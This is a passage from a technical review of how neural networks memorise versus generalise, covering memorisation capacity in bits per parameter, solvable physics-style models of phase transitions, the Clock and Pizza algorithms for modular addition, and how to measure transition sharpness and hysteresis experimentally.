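Memorisation can be measured by compression. A sequence of 10 tokens, each chosen at random from 1,024 possibilities, contains 100 bits of information. If a trained model gives that sequence a probability of 2⁻³⁰, we could use the model to compress it to about 30 bits, so the model has stored the other 70. The total memorised is the sum of these savings over the training set. As the training set grows, this total levels off, and that plateau is the model's capacity.

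GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using full instead of half precision for each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision didn't go towards memorising.

Morris and colleagues varied the embedding length from 32 to 256 at four different depths. Wider models stored more in total because they had more parameters, but width had no consistent effect on how much each parameter stored:

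| Layers | Bits per parameter at embedding length 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.23 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 4.16 | 4.08 | 3.99 | 4.01 |
| 4 | 3.92 | 3.98 | 3.78 | 3.68 |
| 8 | 3.02 | 3.83 | 3.89 | 3.96 |

*Full-precision models.*

These experiments varied width separately from depth, but they did not vary the width of one kind of layer alone. Each extra layer has about 12d² parameters for an embedding length of d, which suggests that attention and the feed-forward layer widened together.

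Song and Ye used the same kind of test to get their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the 3.6 measured for GPT models. They trained transformers of six widths, with two seeds for each setting. A straight line fitted their results well, so capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in both studies, but the amount per parameter evidently depends on the architecture, the data or the training method.

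With real text, a model can give a passage a high probability because it has memorised the passage or because it knows the language. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model with a much larger one trained on more text. If the model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ and the larger one gives it 2⁻⁸⁰, they count 30 bits as unintended memorisation. If the larger model finds the passage at least as likely, they count none. The count depends on the choice of larger model, which may have memorised some passages or failed to learn some general patterns.

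Morris and colleagues found that models memorised text until they reached their capacity. With larger datasets, unintended memorisation fell and the models relied more on general patterns. Double descent began at about the point where the information in the data exceeded the model's capacity. They call the start of generalisation "grokking", but the control parameter here is the amount of data, not the length of training.

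Capacity seems to matter more in these results than in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments, possibly because Morris and colleagues trained their models until memorisation levelled off. Training for that long would tend to reveal a limit on capacity and hide differences in speed. The text experiments compared models by total size, so they don't isolate the effect of width.

Large language models are normally far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. It therefore can't have memorised most of its training data, although it could have memorised particular passages word for word.

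### Image generators and the length of training

Diffusion models generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A model that minimised its training error perfectly on a finite set of images would be an ideal memoriser, generating only copies of them. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) explains why trained models often produce new images instead.

The explanation depends on two training times. After the earlier one, the model generates good images, and after the later one, it starts to reproduce its training images. The later time grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the earlier one barely changes. A larger dataset therefore leaves a longer period in which to stop training before memorisation begins. Wider networks start memorising sooner, which shortens that period.

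The resulting diagram uses dataset size and network size as control parameters and has three regions. A large network trained on few images memorises them quickly. With more images, it generalises as long as training stops in time. With enough images for its size, it can't memorise them however long it trains. The last two regions resemble those in the Markov-chain experiments, where learning speed sets one boundary and capacity sets the other. Widening these image networks enlarges many layers at once, so the diagram can't show which layers matter.

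### Replacing attention after training

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested how much pretrained language models rely on input-dependent attention. They replaced the learned attention matrices with constant ones, averaged over many inputs. This is similar to lowering the attention rate from 1 to 0 after training, except that the constants come from the model's own attention. The models lost surprisingly little accuracy on a set of language tasks, though the models that had performed better before the change lost more.

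By contrast, bypassing attention in the deeper layers of Pythia and GPT-Neo stopped them from reproducing memorised text, so weakening attention seems to harm word-for-word recall more than general abilities. The comparison is rough because averaging attention still moves information between tokens, while bypassing it doesn't.

To find out whether weak attention makes a language model less likely to memorise in the first place, researchers would have to train models from scratch at several attention rates, as Zhong and colleagues did for modular addition.

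### A switch caused by the input

A single trained model may also use different methods for different inputs. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, studied how Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, adds numbers with one to eight digits. They kept the architecture and weights fixed, so differences in width or attention strength could not have caused any change they found.

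They divided the problems into 64 classes by the number of digits in each number. For each class, they ran the model on one problem, copied the output of a single attention head into a run on another problem, and measured how far this moved the model towards the first problem's answer. They repeated this for every head to find which ones mattered for that class.

The maps fell roughly into three groups: problems where both numbers had the same number of digits, problems where one number had a single digit, and the rest. Sun and colleagues interpret these groups as different algorithms with sharp transitions between them, though they describe the evidence as preliminary.

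The maps support the weaker conclusion that the model relies on different heads for different kinds of problem. Two sets of heads could carry out the same steps, and the experiment left out the feed-forward layers, where some of the arithmetic may happen. Accuracy also fell as the numbers got longer, so some of the differences may come from the model failing on long problems rather than solving them in another way.

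## What solvable models predict about width and attention

A solvable model is a network and a task simple enough that we can calculate where one solution replaces another without training many networks. Physicists developed the method to study materials, and researchers have since used it to calculate how the boundaries between a neural network's solutions depend on data, width or the type of attention. None of the theories below includes both Clock and Pizza as options, so none predicts where the boundary between them lies. But they do show when a change of solution should be abrupt and why extra width can help in one model and hurt in another.

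### Two ways for the lowest minimum to change

Suppose a single order parameter m describes a network. It might measure how closely the hidden units match the rule behind the data. The probability of finding the network at m is proportional to e^(−D·f(m)), where D is the size of the system and f(m) combines the training error, the weight decay penalty and the number of weight settings that give the same m. When D is large, nearly all the probability is concentrated at the lowest minimum of f. A transition happens when a change in the control parameter moves the lowest minimum to a different value of m.

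It can move in two ways. Take the function

f(m) = r·m² − 2m³ + m⁴

where r is the control parameter. For any positive r there is a minimum at m = 0, and when r is below 1.125 there is another at m = (3 + √(9 − 8r))/4. At r = 1 the function equals m²(m − 1)², so the minima at 0 and 1 are equally low. Just above r = 1 the minimum at 0 is lower, and just below it the other one is. The most likely value of m therefore jumps from 0 to 1, which makes this a **first-order transition**.

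Now take

g(m) = (r − 1)·m² + m⁴

This has a single minimum at 0 when r is at least 1. As r falls below 1, the minimum splits into two, at ±√((1 − r)/2), which move apart gradually from 0 in a **continuous transition**.

| r | m at the lowest minimum of f | m at the lowest minimum of g (positive branch) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

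Even the jump in f is perfectly abrupt only in an infinite system. Close to r = 1, the odds in favour of the minimum near m = 1 are about e^(D(1 − r)), so its share of the probability rises from 10% to 90% as r falls by about 4.4/D. That interval is 0.044 for D = 100 and 0.0044 for D = 1,000. The stronger sense of a "sharp" boundary requires the interval to shrink in this way.

### Hysteresis

In a first-order transition, the old minimum still exists when the new one becomes lower. At r = 1, a barrier of height 0.0625 separates the minima of f. With D = 1,000, the system is about 10²⁷ times less likely to be at the top of that barrier than at either minimum, so it can stay for a very long time in a minimum that is no longer the lowest, which physicists call a metastable state.

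If we start at r = 1.2 and slowly lower r, m can stay at 0 until r reaches 0, where the minimum at m = 0 vanishes. If we then raise r, m can stay near 1 until r passes 1.125. The value of r at which the system switches therefore depends on whether r is falling or rising, which is called **hysteresis**. The function g doesn't produce hysteresis because it has no barrier between an old and a new minimum.

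Hysteresis could help settle whether Clock and Pizza are separate solutions. If they are, each should have its own minimum, and a trained Clock network might keep using Clock when an experimenter gradually lowers its attention rate past the point where new networks learn Pizza. If they are instead two ends of a continuous range, with the phases of the hidden units drifting apart as attention strengthens, there would be one minimum that moves, and the network should change at the same attention rate whether the rate is rising or falling. Zhong and colleagues started every run from random weights, so their sweep can't distinguish these possibilities. An experiment would also have to change the attention rate at several speeds, because slow learning alone would also make the network lag in both directions.

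### A first-order transition in a two-layer network

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a cost function for networks with one hidden layer of N units. In their simpler task, each input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a bell curve, and a fixed list of weights w\* (the "teacher") determines the answer. With z = w\*·x, the answer is

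y = z + ε(z³ − 3z)

and their experiments use ε = −0.3. The linear part is easy to learn and the cubic part is harder.

The networks were trained with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with weight decay and random noise added at every step. After enough steps, the weights reach an equilibrium that doesn't depend on their starting point. At equilibrium, weight settings with lower loss, including the weight-decay penalty, are more likely. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between one hidden unit's weights and w\*.

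Weight decay makes a large Φ costly, but a unit that aligns with w\* also reduces the network's remaining error. The balance between these effects depends on a single combination of control parameters, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction:

u = n²σ_a² ÷ (σ⁴·d·N)

Here n is the number of training examples, σ² is the strength of the noise and σ_a² sets how large the output weights tend to be. More data raises u, while a wider hidden layer lowers it because each unit then contributes a smaller share of the output. With everything else fixed, a layer with four times as many units needs twice as much data to reach the same u.

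When u is below about 30.2, the cost has one minimum, at Φ = 0, and the units only fluctuate around it. At that value, two more minima, at about Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become equally low. Units then begin to align with w\*, but not all at once as in the toy function f, because each unit that aligns reduces the remaining error and so reduces the benefit of aligning the others. The minima therefore stay equally low over a range of u, and the layer contains both aligned and unaligned units. Rubin and colleagues compare this **mixed phase** to water vapour under compression, where each droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure that would turn the rest into liquid. With still more data, all the units align.

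The jump therefore happens in single units, while the whole network's output can change gradually. The same could be true of Clock and Pizza. A smooth change in distance irrelevance, which is measured on the whole network, doesn't rule out an abrupt switch in each unit. To check, researchers could plot the difference between the two input phases for every hidden unit in networks near the boundary. Two separate clusters would suggest a mixture, and one cluster that shifts with the attention rate would suggest a continuous change.

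To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 networks at different sizes, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 input numbers and 3,000 examples. They lowered the noise, which raises u as extra data does. The networks began to learn the cubic part when the noise σ² fell to about 0.18, and the change became sharper as the system grew. With the starting values and this noise level, the formula for u gives 30.2, which is where the theory places the transition. The agreement was weaker close to the transition, as expected for networks of finite size.

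Extreme width can also make a network need many more examples. In the usual infinite-width limit, hidden units barely move from their random starting weights, and such a network would need roughly 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. The finite networks in the experiment learned it from 3,000.

Rubin and colleagues also applied the method to modular addition, using a hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Here the order parameters are the strengths of the waves in each unit's weights. For modulus 401 and 1,000 units, their equations give a mixed phase as σ² falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, and the size of the error falls by 30% over that range. They solved the equations numerically and did not train networks to check them, but they find the results consistent with earlier experiments on the same architecture. They also added an unusual penalty on the sixth power of the wave strengths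 to keep the frequencies independent.

This version of the theory is less informative about memorising than "grokking" in the title suggests. The model trains on every pair in the addition table, so there are no unseen pairs on which a lookup table could fail. The cubic calculation has a similar limitation, because it averages over all possible inputs instead of summing over training examples, which removes the gap between training and test error. In both cases the transition is between units that have learned a feature of the rule and units that haven't.

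The model also gives no reason to expect either Clock or Pizza. The cost of a unit depends on how strong its waves are but not on their phases. Two input waves with equal phases, which produce Pizza-like scores, therefore have the same cost as two equally strong waves with different phases, and layers with widely spread phase differences can produce Clock-like scores. Width changes when the waves appear but doesn't favour any arrangement of phases.

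There is also some dispute about whether grokking in general is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) contrasts the first-order theory with work that treats grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass-like system rather than a phase transition. It points out that a delay before generalisation is compatible with more than one explanation.

### Hidden units that agree with each other but not with the rule

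The theory in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) does have a memorising solution. The teacher now has one hidden layer, and the student has the same design and number of hidden units. The inputs are again random numbers from a bell curve. Training changes only the student's hidden weights, because its output weights are fixed at the teacher's values. The calculation assumes that the hidden layer is wide but has far fewer units than each input has numbers. It describes equilibrium and uses the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from physics.

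Pérez Ortiz and colleagues use two order parameters to tell the solutions apart. One measures how closely the units of two students trained on the same data match each other, and the other measures how closely a student's units match the teacher's.

| Phase | Do two students' units match each other? | Do they match the teacher's units? |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation-symmetric | No | No |
| Memorization | Yes | No |
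| Specialization | Yes | Yes |

In the permutation-symmetric phase, every student unit resembles all the teacher's units equally, so no unit has a distinct role. In the memorization phase, the units take on distinct roles, but these come from the particular training examples rather than the rule, so the student generalises poorly. According to the theory, two networks in this phase that share a training set would learn much the same thing, so their agreement isn't enough to show that they have found the rule.

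The control parameter is the number of training examples divided by the number of trainable weights. As it rises, the student eventually enters the specialization phase. Whether this transition is abrupt (first-order) or continuous depends on the activation function and the temperature, which is the amount of noise in training. With an S-shaped activation, the transition is first-order at every temperature studied. With ReLU, it is continuous at a moderate temperature but first-order when the noise is close to zero, as in ordinary training. Because the type of transition can change with the noise even when the architecture stays the same, a result from noisy training may not carry over to gradient descent.

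Where the transition is first-order, the solution a student reaches depends on where it starts, as in hysteresis. In simulations with 10 hidden units and 500 numbers per input, students that started close to the teacher stayed in the specialized solution as soon as it existed, even when it wasn't yet the lowest minimum. Students that started from random weights needed more data to find it than the theoretical transition requires. With ordinary gradient descent, they needed about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for the S-shaped activation, or about 11,500 and 12,500 examples for 5,000 trainable weights. An ideal learner would make no errors with 5,000 or more examples.

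The best strength of weight decay changes abruptly at a certain amount of data, which a sweep at one setting would miss. With little data, strong decay works best because it keeps the student in the permutation-symmetric phase and out of the memorization phase. Once there is enough data to learn the rule, the decay has to be much weaker so that the student's units can align with the teacher's. If it is too weak, however, the student may get stuck memorizing.

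At a fixed ratio of examples to weights, doubling the number of hidden units doubles the data needed. But in this theory the teacher widens along with the student, so a wider student also has a more complicated rule to learn. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when the network widens and the task stays the same, as in the modular addition experiments. Those networks also fall outside the theory's range, because Pérez Ortiz and colleagues assume far fewer hidden units than inputs, while the feed-forward layer in the sweep by Zhong and colleagues had four times as many units as embedding dimensions. The model also has no attention, so it makes no prediction about Clock and Pizza.

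### When gradient descent can find the rule

Equilibrium theories describe the solution favored at equilibrium, which gradient descent may never reach. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) analyzes gradient descent without added noise, starting from random weights. The inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, and the target output depends on only a few directions in input space. The number of examples n and the input dimension d go to infinity at a fixed ratio n/d, while the number of hidden units stays fixed. Training changes only the hidden weights.

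Montanari and Wang's main example is y = z², where z = θ\*·x and the network has to find the direction θ\*. This is difficult because z and −z give the same y. An example with y = 4 could have z = 2 or z = −2, and over many examples the two cancel out, so the slope of the training error gives no useful information about θ\*. They prove that a very large network learns essentially nothing about θ\* in any fixed number of gradient steps.

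Learning can still happen through the curvature of the training error. After the first steps, the network reaches a region that is nearly flat but may curve downwards in some directions. If one of those directions has a component along θ\*, training can slowly move that way. Montanari and Wang calculate the value of n/d above which such a direction exists. Below this threshold, the downward-curving directions have no component along θ\*.

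For a single hidden unit with a GeLU activation, the calculated threshold is about 6.0 examples for each number in the input. For another activation, shaped like a parabola that flattens out, it is about 3.6. In simulations with inputs of up to 4,000 numbers and 60 runs per setting, success rates rose from near zero to near one at about these values. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5 examples per number, so the GeLU network needs about twelve times as much data as that algorithm. Starting gradient descent from a well-chosen guess instead of random weights reduced the data requirement about fivefold.

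The curvature calculation is rigorous only for a fixed number of steps as the system grows, but the number of steps needed to escape the flat region grows with the logarithm of d. The claim that the curvature threshold also determines what the network eventually learns is therefore a conjecture, though the simulations support it.

The theory explains delayed generalisation. Near the threshold, the loss curves downwards only slightly along the useful direction, so the network leaves the flat region slowly and the delay grows. With 5,000 input numbers and a ratio of 5, the GeLU unit never found the direction. At a ratio of 10, its training error fell early and its test error followed after about 300 steps. At 15, the delay was about 100 steps, and at 50 the network learned quickly with hardly any gap between training and test error.

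Something similar might explain why a network with full attention can look like Pizza early in training and become a Clock later. Attention weights come from the product of learned query and key weights. When both are close to zero, changing either one alone has almost no effect, so the network may have to learn input-dependent attention through the curvature of the loss, whereas it can directly learn to add the embeddings. This is only an analogy because Montanari and Wang don't consider attention, and their thresholds can't be used to predict the boundary between Clock and Pizza.

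### Why the theories disagree about width

Montanari and Wang could not practically calculate the threshold for wide networks, so they simulated networks with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 hidden units. Going from one unit to five lowered the threshold from about 6.0 to about 3.5 examples per input number. But the threshold rose slightly when they increased both quantities together, from 4 hidden units and 400 input numbers to 12 hidden units and 1,200 input numbers. It is still unknown whether the threshold would keep falling in much wider networks.

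These results seem to contradict the formula of Rubin and colleagues, in which a wider layer needs more data. The theories differ in what they hold fixed:

| Source | What gets wider | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, formula | The student, with the same rule to learn | More, in proportion to the square root of the width |
| Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, theory | The student and the teacher | More, in proportion to the width |
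| Montanari and Wang, simulation | The student, from one unit to five | Fewer |
| Montanari and Wang, simulation | The student and the list of input numbers | Slightly more per input number |

In the formula of Rubin and colleagues, width matters because it changes how strongly each solution is favored at equilibrium. In the simulations, extra units may instead help gradient descent find a solution that was already available, since each unit starts from a different random point. Montanari and Wang count a run as a success if any one unit aligns with θ\*, so a wider network also has more chances to succeed. A measure based on the network's predictions might show a smaller benefit.

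We therefore can't use any one of these theories to explain why wider transformers needed less data to generalise in the sweeps on arithmetic tasks. Any explanation has to specify which layer widens, how weight decay changes with width and whether the network trains long enough to reach the solution that weight decay favours.

### Attention by position or by content

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning*, analysed a layer that can attend to tokens because of where they are or because of what they contain. Each sequence has two tokens, and each token is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve. The correct output is a mixture of the tokens, with mixing weights

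T = (1 − ω)·(weights that depend on content) + ω·A

where A is a fixed matrix. In their main example, A gives each token a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other token, and ω = 0.3.

The blend in this formula is part of the task, so ω measures how much the correct answer depends on position. Zhong and colleagues used a very similar formula to blend learned attention with a constant matrix inside their network. The network that Cui and colleagues study always has ordinary learned attention, so ω is not an attention rate.

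The attention layer has one head and a single list of d trainable weights. It adds a fixed marker to each token to indicate its position before computing attention. Two order parameters describe what the layer has learned. One is the overlap of its weights with the position markers, and the other is their overlap with the content weights, which determine the content-dependent part of the task. Cui and colleagues found two important minima of the training error. The **positional solution** overlaps with the markers but not with the content weights, and the **semantic solution** does the reverse.

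For a sizeable range of ω, the positional solution has the lower training error (including a penalty on large weights) when n/d is below a critical value, and the semantic solution has the lower error above it. The critical value grows with ω because the content-dependent part of the task becomes harder to detect. The two solutions are separate minima, as in the function f, and the amount of data is the control parameter that determines which is lower. The positional solution may be favored at small n/d because the position markers are given in advance, while the layer has to estimate all d content weights from its examples.

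Below the critical amount of data, learned attention performed worse than a much simpler layer whose mixing weights can't depend on content. It overtook the simpler layer only once it had enough data for the semantic solution, and in some cases it needed a little more.

The theory applies when n and d are both very large, and it relies on one mathematical step that Cui and colleagues have not proved. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with it, but their starting weights were chosen to reach each solution. Gradient descent started at the position markers for the positional solution and at the correct content weights for the semantic one, and those content weights wouldn't be known when training a real network. From random starting weights, training could end in either solution or get stuck somewhere else. The theory therefore shows which solution is best for a given amount of data, but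 it doesn't predict which one a network will learn.

This result might extend to modular addition, where Pizza works with constant attention and Clock needs attention that depends on the inputs. If it does, less data would favour Pizza. Longer embeddings would also favour Pizza at a fixed amount of data, because the critical number of examples is proportional to the embedding dimension d. Zhong and colleagues saw the boundary move in this direction.

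But the model of Cui and colleagues differs from modular addition in two ways. First, more data favours the semantic solution in their model because the positional one can't reproduce the correct output. In modular addition, both Clock and Pizza fit the data perfectly, so there is no obvious reason for extra data to favour either. Second, each extra dimension in the model adds another random number to every token, whereas a longer embedding in modular addition still represents one of the same 59 symbols. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs throughout, so repeating their sweep with a smaller share would be an easy way to test whether the boundary depends on the amount of data.

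Alemanno's model and Nguyen and Reddy's theory treat attention strength as a control parameter. But both describe a choice between memorising and generalising, so they don't apply directly to a choice between two solutions that generalise equally well.

### What a theory of the Clock and Pizza boundary would need

Recent work by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan analyzes modular addition under training that is closer to practice, following the actual training steps without assuming equilibrium. They prove that, for every prime modulus from 101 upwards, a sufficiently wide ReLU network can go from getting no unseen pairs right to getting all of them right while it classifies every training pair correctly. But the proof starts from specially constructed weights, and they haven't proved that a network with random starting weights would reach the region containing them. The theorem requires a wide enough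 layer but gives no formula for how the result changes as the layer widens, and the network has no attention.

To predict the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found, a theory would have to give the cost of both algorithms as a function of width and attention rate. We can get a rough idea of its form from the attention layer alone. In their design, a head's weights must grow as 1/(1 − α/2) to keep the sum that Pizza uses at the same size, and as 1/α to do the same for the product that Clock uses, where α is the attention rate. Weight decay penalises the square of the weights, so suppose that the costs are

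Pizza: A ÷ (1 − α/2)²

Clock: B ÷ α²

where A is Pizza's cost at α = 0 and B is Clock's cost at α = 1. The costs are equal when

α = 1 ÷ (½ + √(A/B))

| A/B | Attention rate at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 |

This calculation is invented and ignores the rest of the network, but it has the right general behaviour, favouring Pizza at low attention rates and Clock at high ones. If widening the network lowers A relative to B, the boundary between them moves to higher attention rates, and once A falls below a quarter of B, the calculation favours Pizza even with full attention. That would be consistent with the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues found at width 1,024.

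The calculation can't determine how A/B depends on width. Experimenters could estimate this by training Clock and Pizza networks at several widths, scaling them so that they separate right answers from wrong ones by the same margin, and comparing the sizes of their weights. If the ratio stayed constant as the networks widened, the size of the weights could not explain why the boundary moves, and the explanation would have to be how easily gradient descent finds each solution.

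## Measuring a transition and comparing it across settings

A theory of the boundary between the Clock and Pizza algorithms would have to predict where the boundary lies and how abruptly networks change from one algorithm to the other. Experimenters can measure both, but the usual sweep, with about one run per setting, locates the boundary fairly well and gives little idea of how abrupt the change is.

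### Fitting a boundary

Suppose we train many networks at different attention rates α and widths d, and label each one as Pizza or Clock. Logistic regression estimates the chance of Pizza, P, through its log odds. With invented numbers, the result might be

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = 8 − 20α + 3·log₂(d/128)

At the boundary both algorithms are equally likely, so the right-hand side is zero. Solving for α gives

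α = 0.4 + 0.15·log₂(d/128)

The boundary is at 0.40 for width 128, and each doubling of the width raises it by 0.15, so it reaches 0.70 at width 512.

The slope shows how gradual the change is. The log odds are 2.2 when P is 90% and −2.2 when P is 10%, so the range between these points is 4.39 divided by the slope. At width 128, the share of Pizza networks falls from 90% to 10% over an attention rate range of 4.39 ÷ 20 = 0.22, from 0.29 to 0.51. By the same calculation, at an attention rate of 0.4, the share rises from 10% to 90% over 4.39 ÷ 3 = 1.46 doublings of width, from about 77 to 213.

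The position of a boundary is much easier to measure than its slope. By the standard formulas, 20 seeds at each of 11 evenly spaced attention rates, all at width 128, would locate this boundary to within about 0.03. The slope could still be anywhere from about 13 to 27, so the 10% to 90% range could be from 0.16 to 0.34 wide. Most of those 220 runs are nearly useless for estimating the slope because they are at settings where almost every network learns the same algorithm. It would be better to find the boundary roughly and then do most of the runs close to it.

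A coarse grid can make the slope look infinite. If every run at 0.3 is Pizza and every run at 0.5 is Clock, the steepest possible curve fits best, but we have learned only that most of the change happens somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5.

Another problem is that some networks learn neither algorithm. Suppose that at some attention rate 20% of networks learn Pizza, 2% learn Clock and 78% have non-circular embeddings. Pizza then accounts for 91% of the circular networks but only 20% of all networks. Zhong and colleagues fitted their boundary only to circular networks, so it describes which algorithm is more common among those. Logistic regression with three outcomes would include the rest.

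### Many seeds at one setting

The fitted curve can't show whether individual networks switch from one algorithm to the other or change gradually. Two invented populations at width 128 illustrate this. In one, every Pizza network has a distance irrelevance near 0.20 and every Clock network has one near 0.85. In the other, there is only one kind of network, and its average distance irrelevance rises steadily from 0.34 to 0.99 as the attention rate goes from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.056 between seeds. If we label every network below 0.6 as Pizza, both populations give practically the same boundary and the same range:

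| Attention rate | Share labelled Pizza | Scores if there are two kinds of network | Scores if there is one kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 90% | Nine in ten near 0.20, the rest near 0.85 | Centred on 0.53 |
| 0.40 | 50% | Half near 0.20, half near 0.85 | Centred on 0.60 |
| 0.51 | 10% | One in ten near 0.20, the rest near 0.85 | Centred on 0.67 |

To tell them apart, we need to train networks from many seeds at a single setting near the boundary and plot a histogram of their scores. Ten seeds are often too few. If one network in ten learns the rarer solution, ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Zhong and colleagues plotted the scores of their networks, and most were low on one measurement or the other. But they pooled networks from many attention rates and widths, so the plot can't show whether networks at one setting form two groups.

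Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured a performance transition in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As width increased, the most common score jumped, while the share of successful networks rose gradually.

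A phase boundary drawn where the most common solution changes is always sharp, even if the new solution's share only rises from 49% to 51%, so a sharp boundary is not evidence that what networks are likely to learn changes abruptly.

These experiments did show an abrupt change, but at a smaller size. No network with one attention head per layer could add the longer numbers, whereas a cluster of networks with two heads could. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Because most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, an experimenter with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

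The closest parallel to Clock and Pizza is another of their experiments, in which small language models learned to turn statements into questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main auxiliary both fitted all the training examples, but only the second rule works for a sentence like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". With three layers, most of the 80 seeds got about 70% of such sentences right, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most got everything right and some got everything wrong, so each network was more consistent but the results varied more between seeds.

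Zhao and colleagues also checked for clusters with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest single-peaked distribution. The test would be easy to add to the modular-addition sweep, given enough seeds at each setting.

### Growing the network

In a physical phase transition, the range over which the outcome changes shrinks as the system grows. To test for this, we fit a separate curve at each width and compare the ranges. In the invented example, ranges of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.055 at widths 128, 256 and 512 would suggest a true phase transition, while a constant range of 0.22 would suggest a gradual preference. The formula above can't detect the difference because it assumes the same slope at every width. Adding a term for α multiplied by log₂ d would let the slope vary with width.

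The boundary moves as the network widens, so comparing widths at one fixed attention rate would confuse this movement with a change in steepness. In the invented example, the boundary reaches an attention rate of 1 at width 2,048, so less than half of the change could be measured in wider networks.

Montanari and Wang fitted a separate S-shaped curve of success rate against amount of data for inputs of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 numbers. The same design, with width in place of input size, would suit the boundary between the Clock and Pizza solutions.

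A study of digit recognition offers some direct evidence that width can sharpen a boundary. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, randomly switched off some of the hidden units, a method known as dropout, and chose the dropout rate separately for training and testing. They distinguished three outcomes by how the test loss responded to more training data:

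- If loss fell, the network had learned the task and could cope with the missing units.
- If loss rose, the network had learned the task but couldn't cope with losing so many units during testing.
- If loss barely changed, the network had never learned, because too many units were missing during training.

They call these phases eumentia, dementia and amentia. The boundary between eumentia and amentia became sharper as they widened five hidden layers from 100 to 200 units each. But they judged this from maps at three widths and did not measure how steep the boundary was.

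The sharpening may also have a mundane cause. At a dropout rate of 70%, a layer of 100 units has 30 active units on average, and that number typically varies by about 15% between random draws. In a layer of 200 units, it varies by about 11%. The level of dropout is therefore more uniform in a wider network, which could sharpen the boundary without any change in how networks learn.

Pan and colleagues analysed the boundary between eumentia and dementia in more detail, but they increased the number of training images instead of the width. With 10% dropout in training, the loss curves for different amounts of data crossed at a testing dropout of about 60%. The curves nearly coincided when the researchers multiplied the distance from this crossing by (ln N)^(1/σ), where N is the number of images and σ is about 0.8. This suggests that the transition narrows very slowly as the amount of data grows.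 Going from 10,000 to 60,000 images would narrow it by only about a fifth.

The fit is also fairly loose, with a reduced chi-squared of 26.6, which means the points typically miss the common curve by about five times their estimated error. A more conventional formula also brought the curves together, though less well on average. Establishing what kind of transition this is would require a much larger range of dataset sizes.

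### Approaching the boundary from both sides

To test for hysteresis, we could train a Pizza network at an attention rate of 0.2 and raise the rate in small steps, training at each step until the measurements stop changing. We would then start with a Clock network at a high attention rate and lower the rate in the same way.

Suppose new networks change at 0.40, the Pizza network changes at 0.52 on the way up, and the Clock network changes at 0.28 on the way down. The gap of 0.24 between the Pizza and Clock networks could be hysteresis or simple delay. If training twice as long at each step shrinks the gap to 0.12, and doubling the training time again shrinks the gap to 0.06, delay is the better explanation. A gap that settles at a fixed size would be strong evidence of hysteresis.

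Some existing experiments come close to this. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalised and trained them on less data, which approaches a boundary from one side. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that the starting point affected how much data a network needed, as did Montanari and Wang. The experiment is more complicated for attention rate because raising the rate in Zhong and colleagues' design also lowers the total attention weight, so each step disturbs the network in two ways. Constant weights of ½ would avoid this.

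### Scores that create jumps

How we score a network can make gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), used this to question reports that large language models acquire some abilities abruptly at a certain size. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one token right, raised to the tenth power:

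| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but on a test of 100 questions it would seem to have no ability until about the second or third row.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores.

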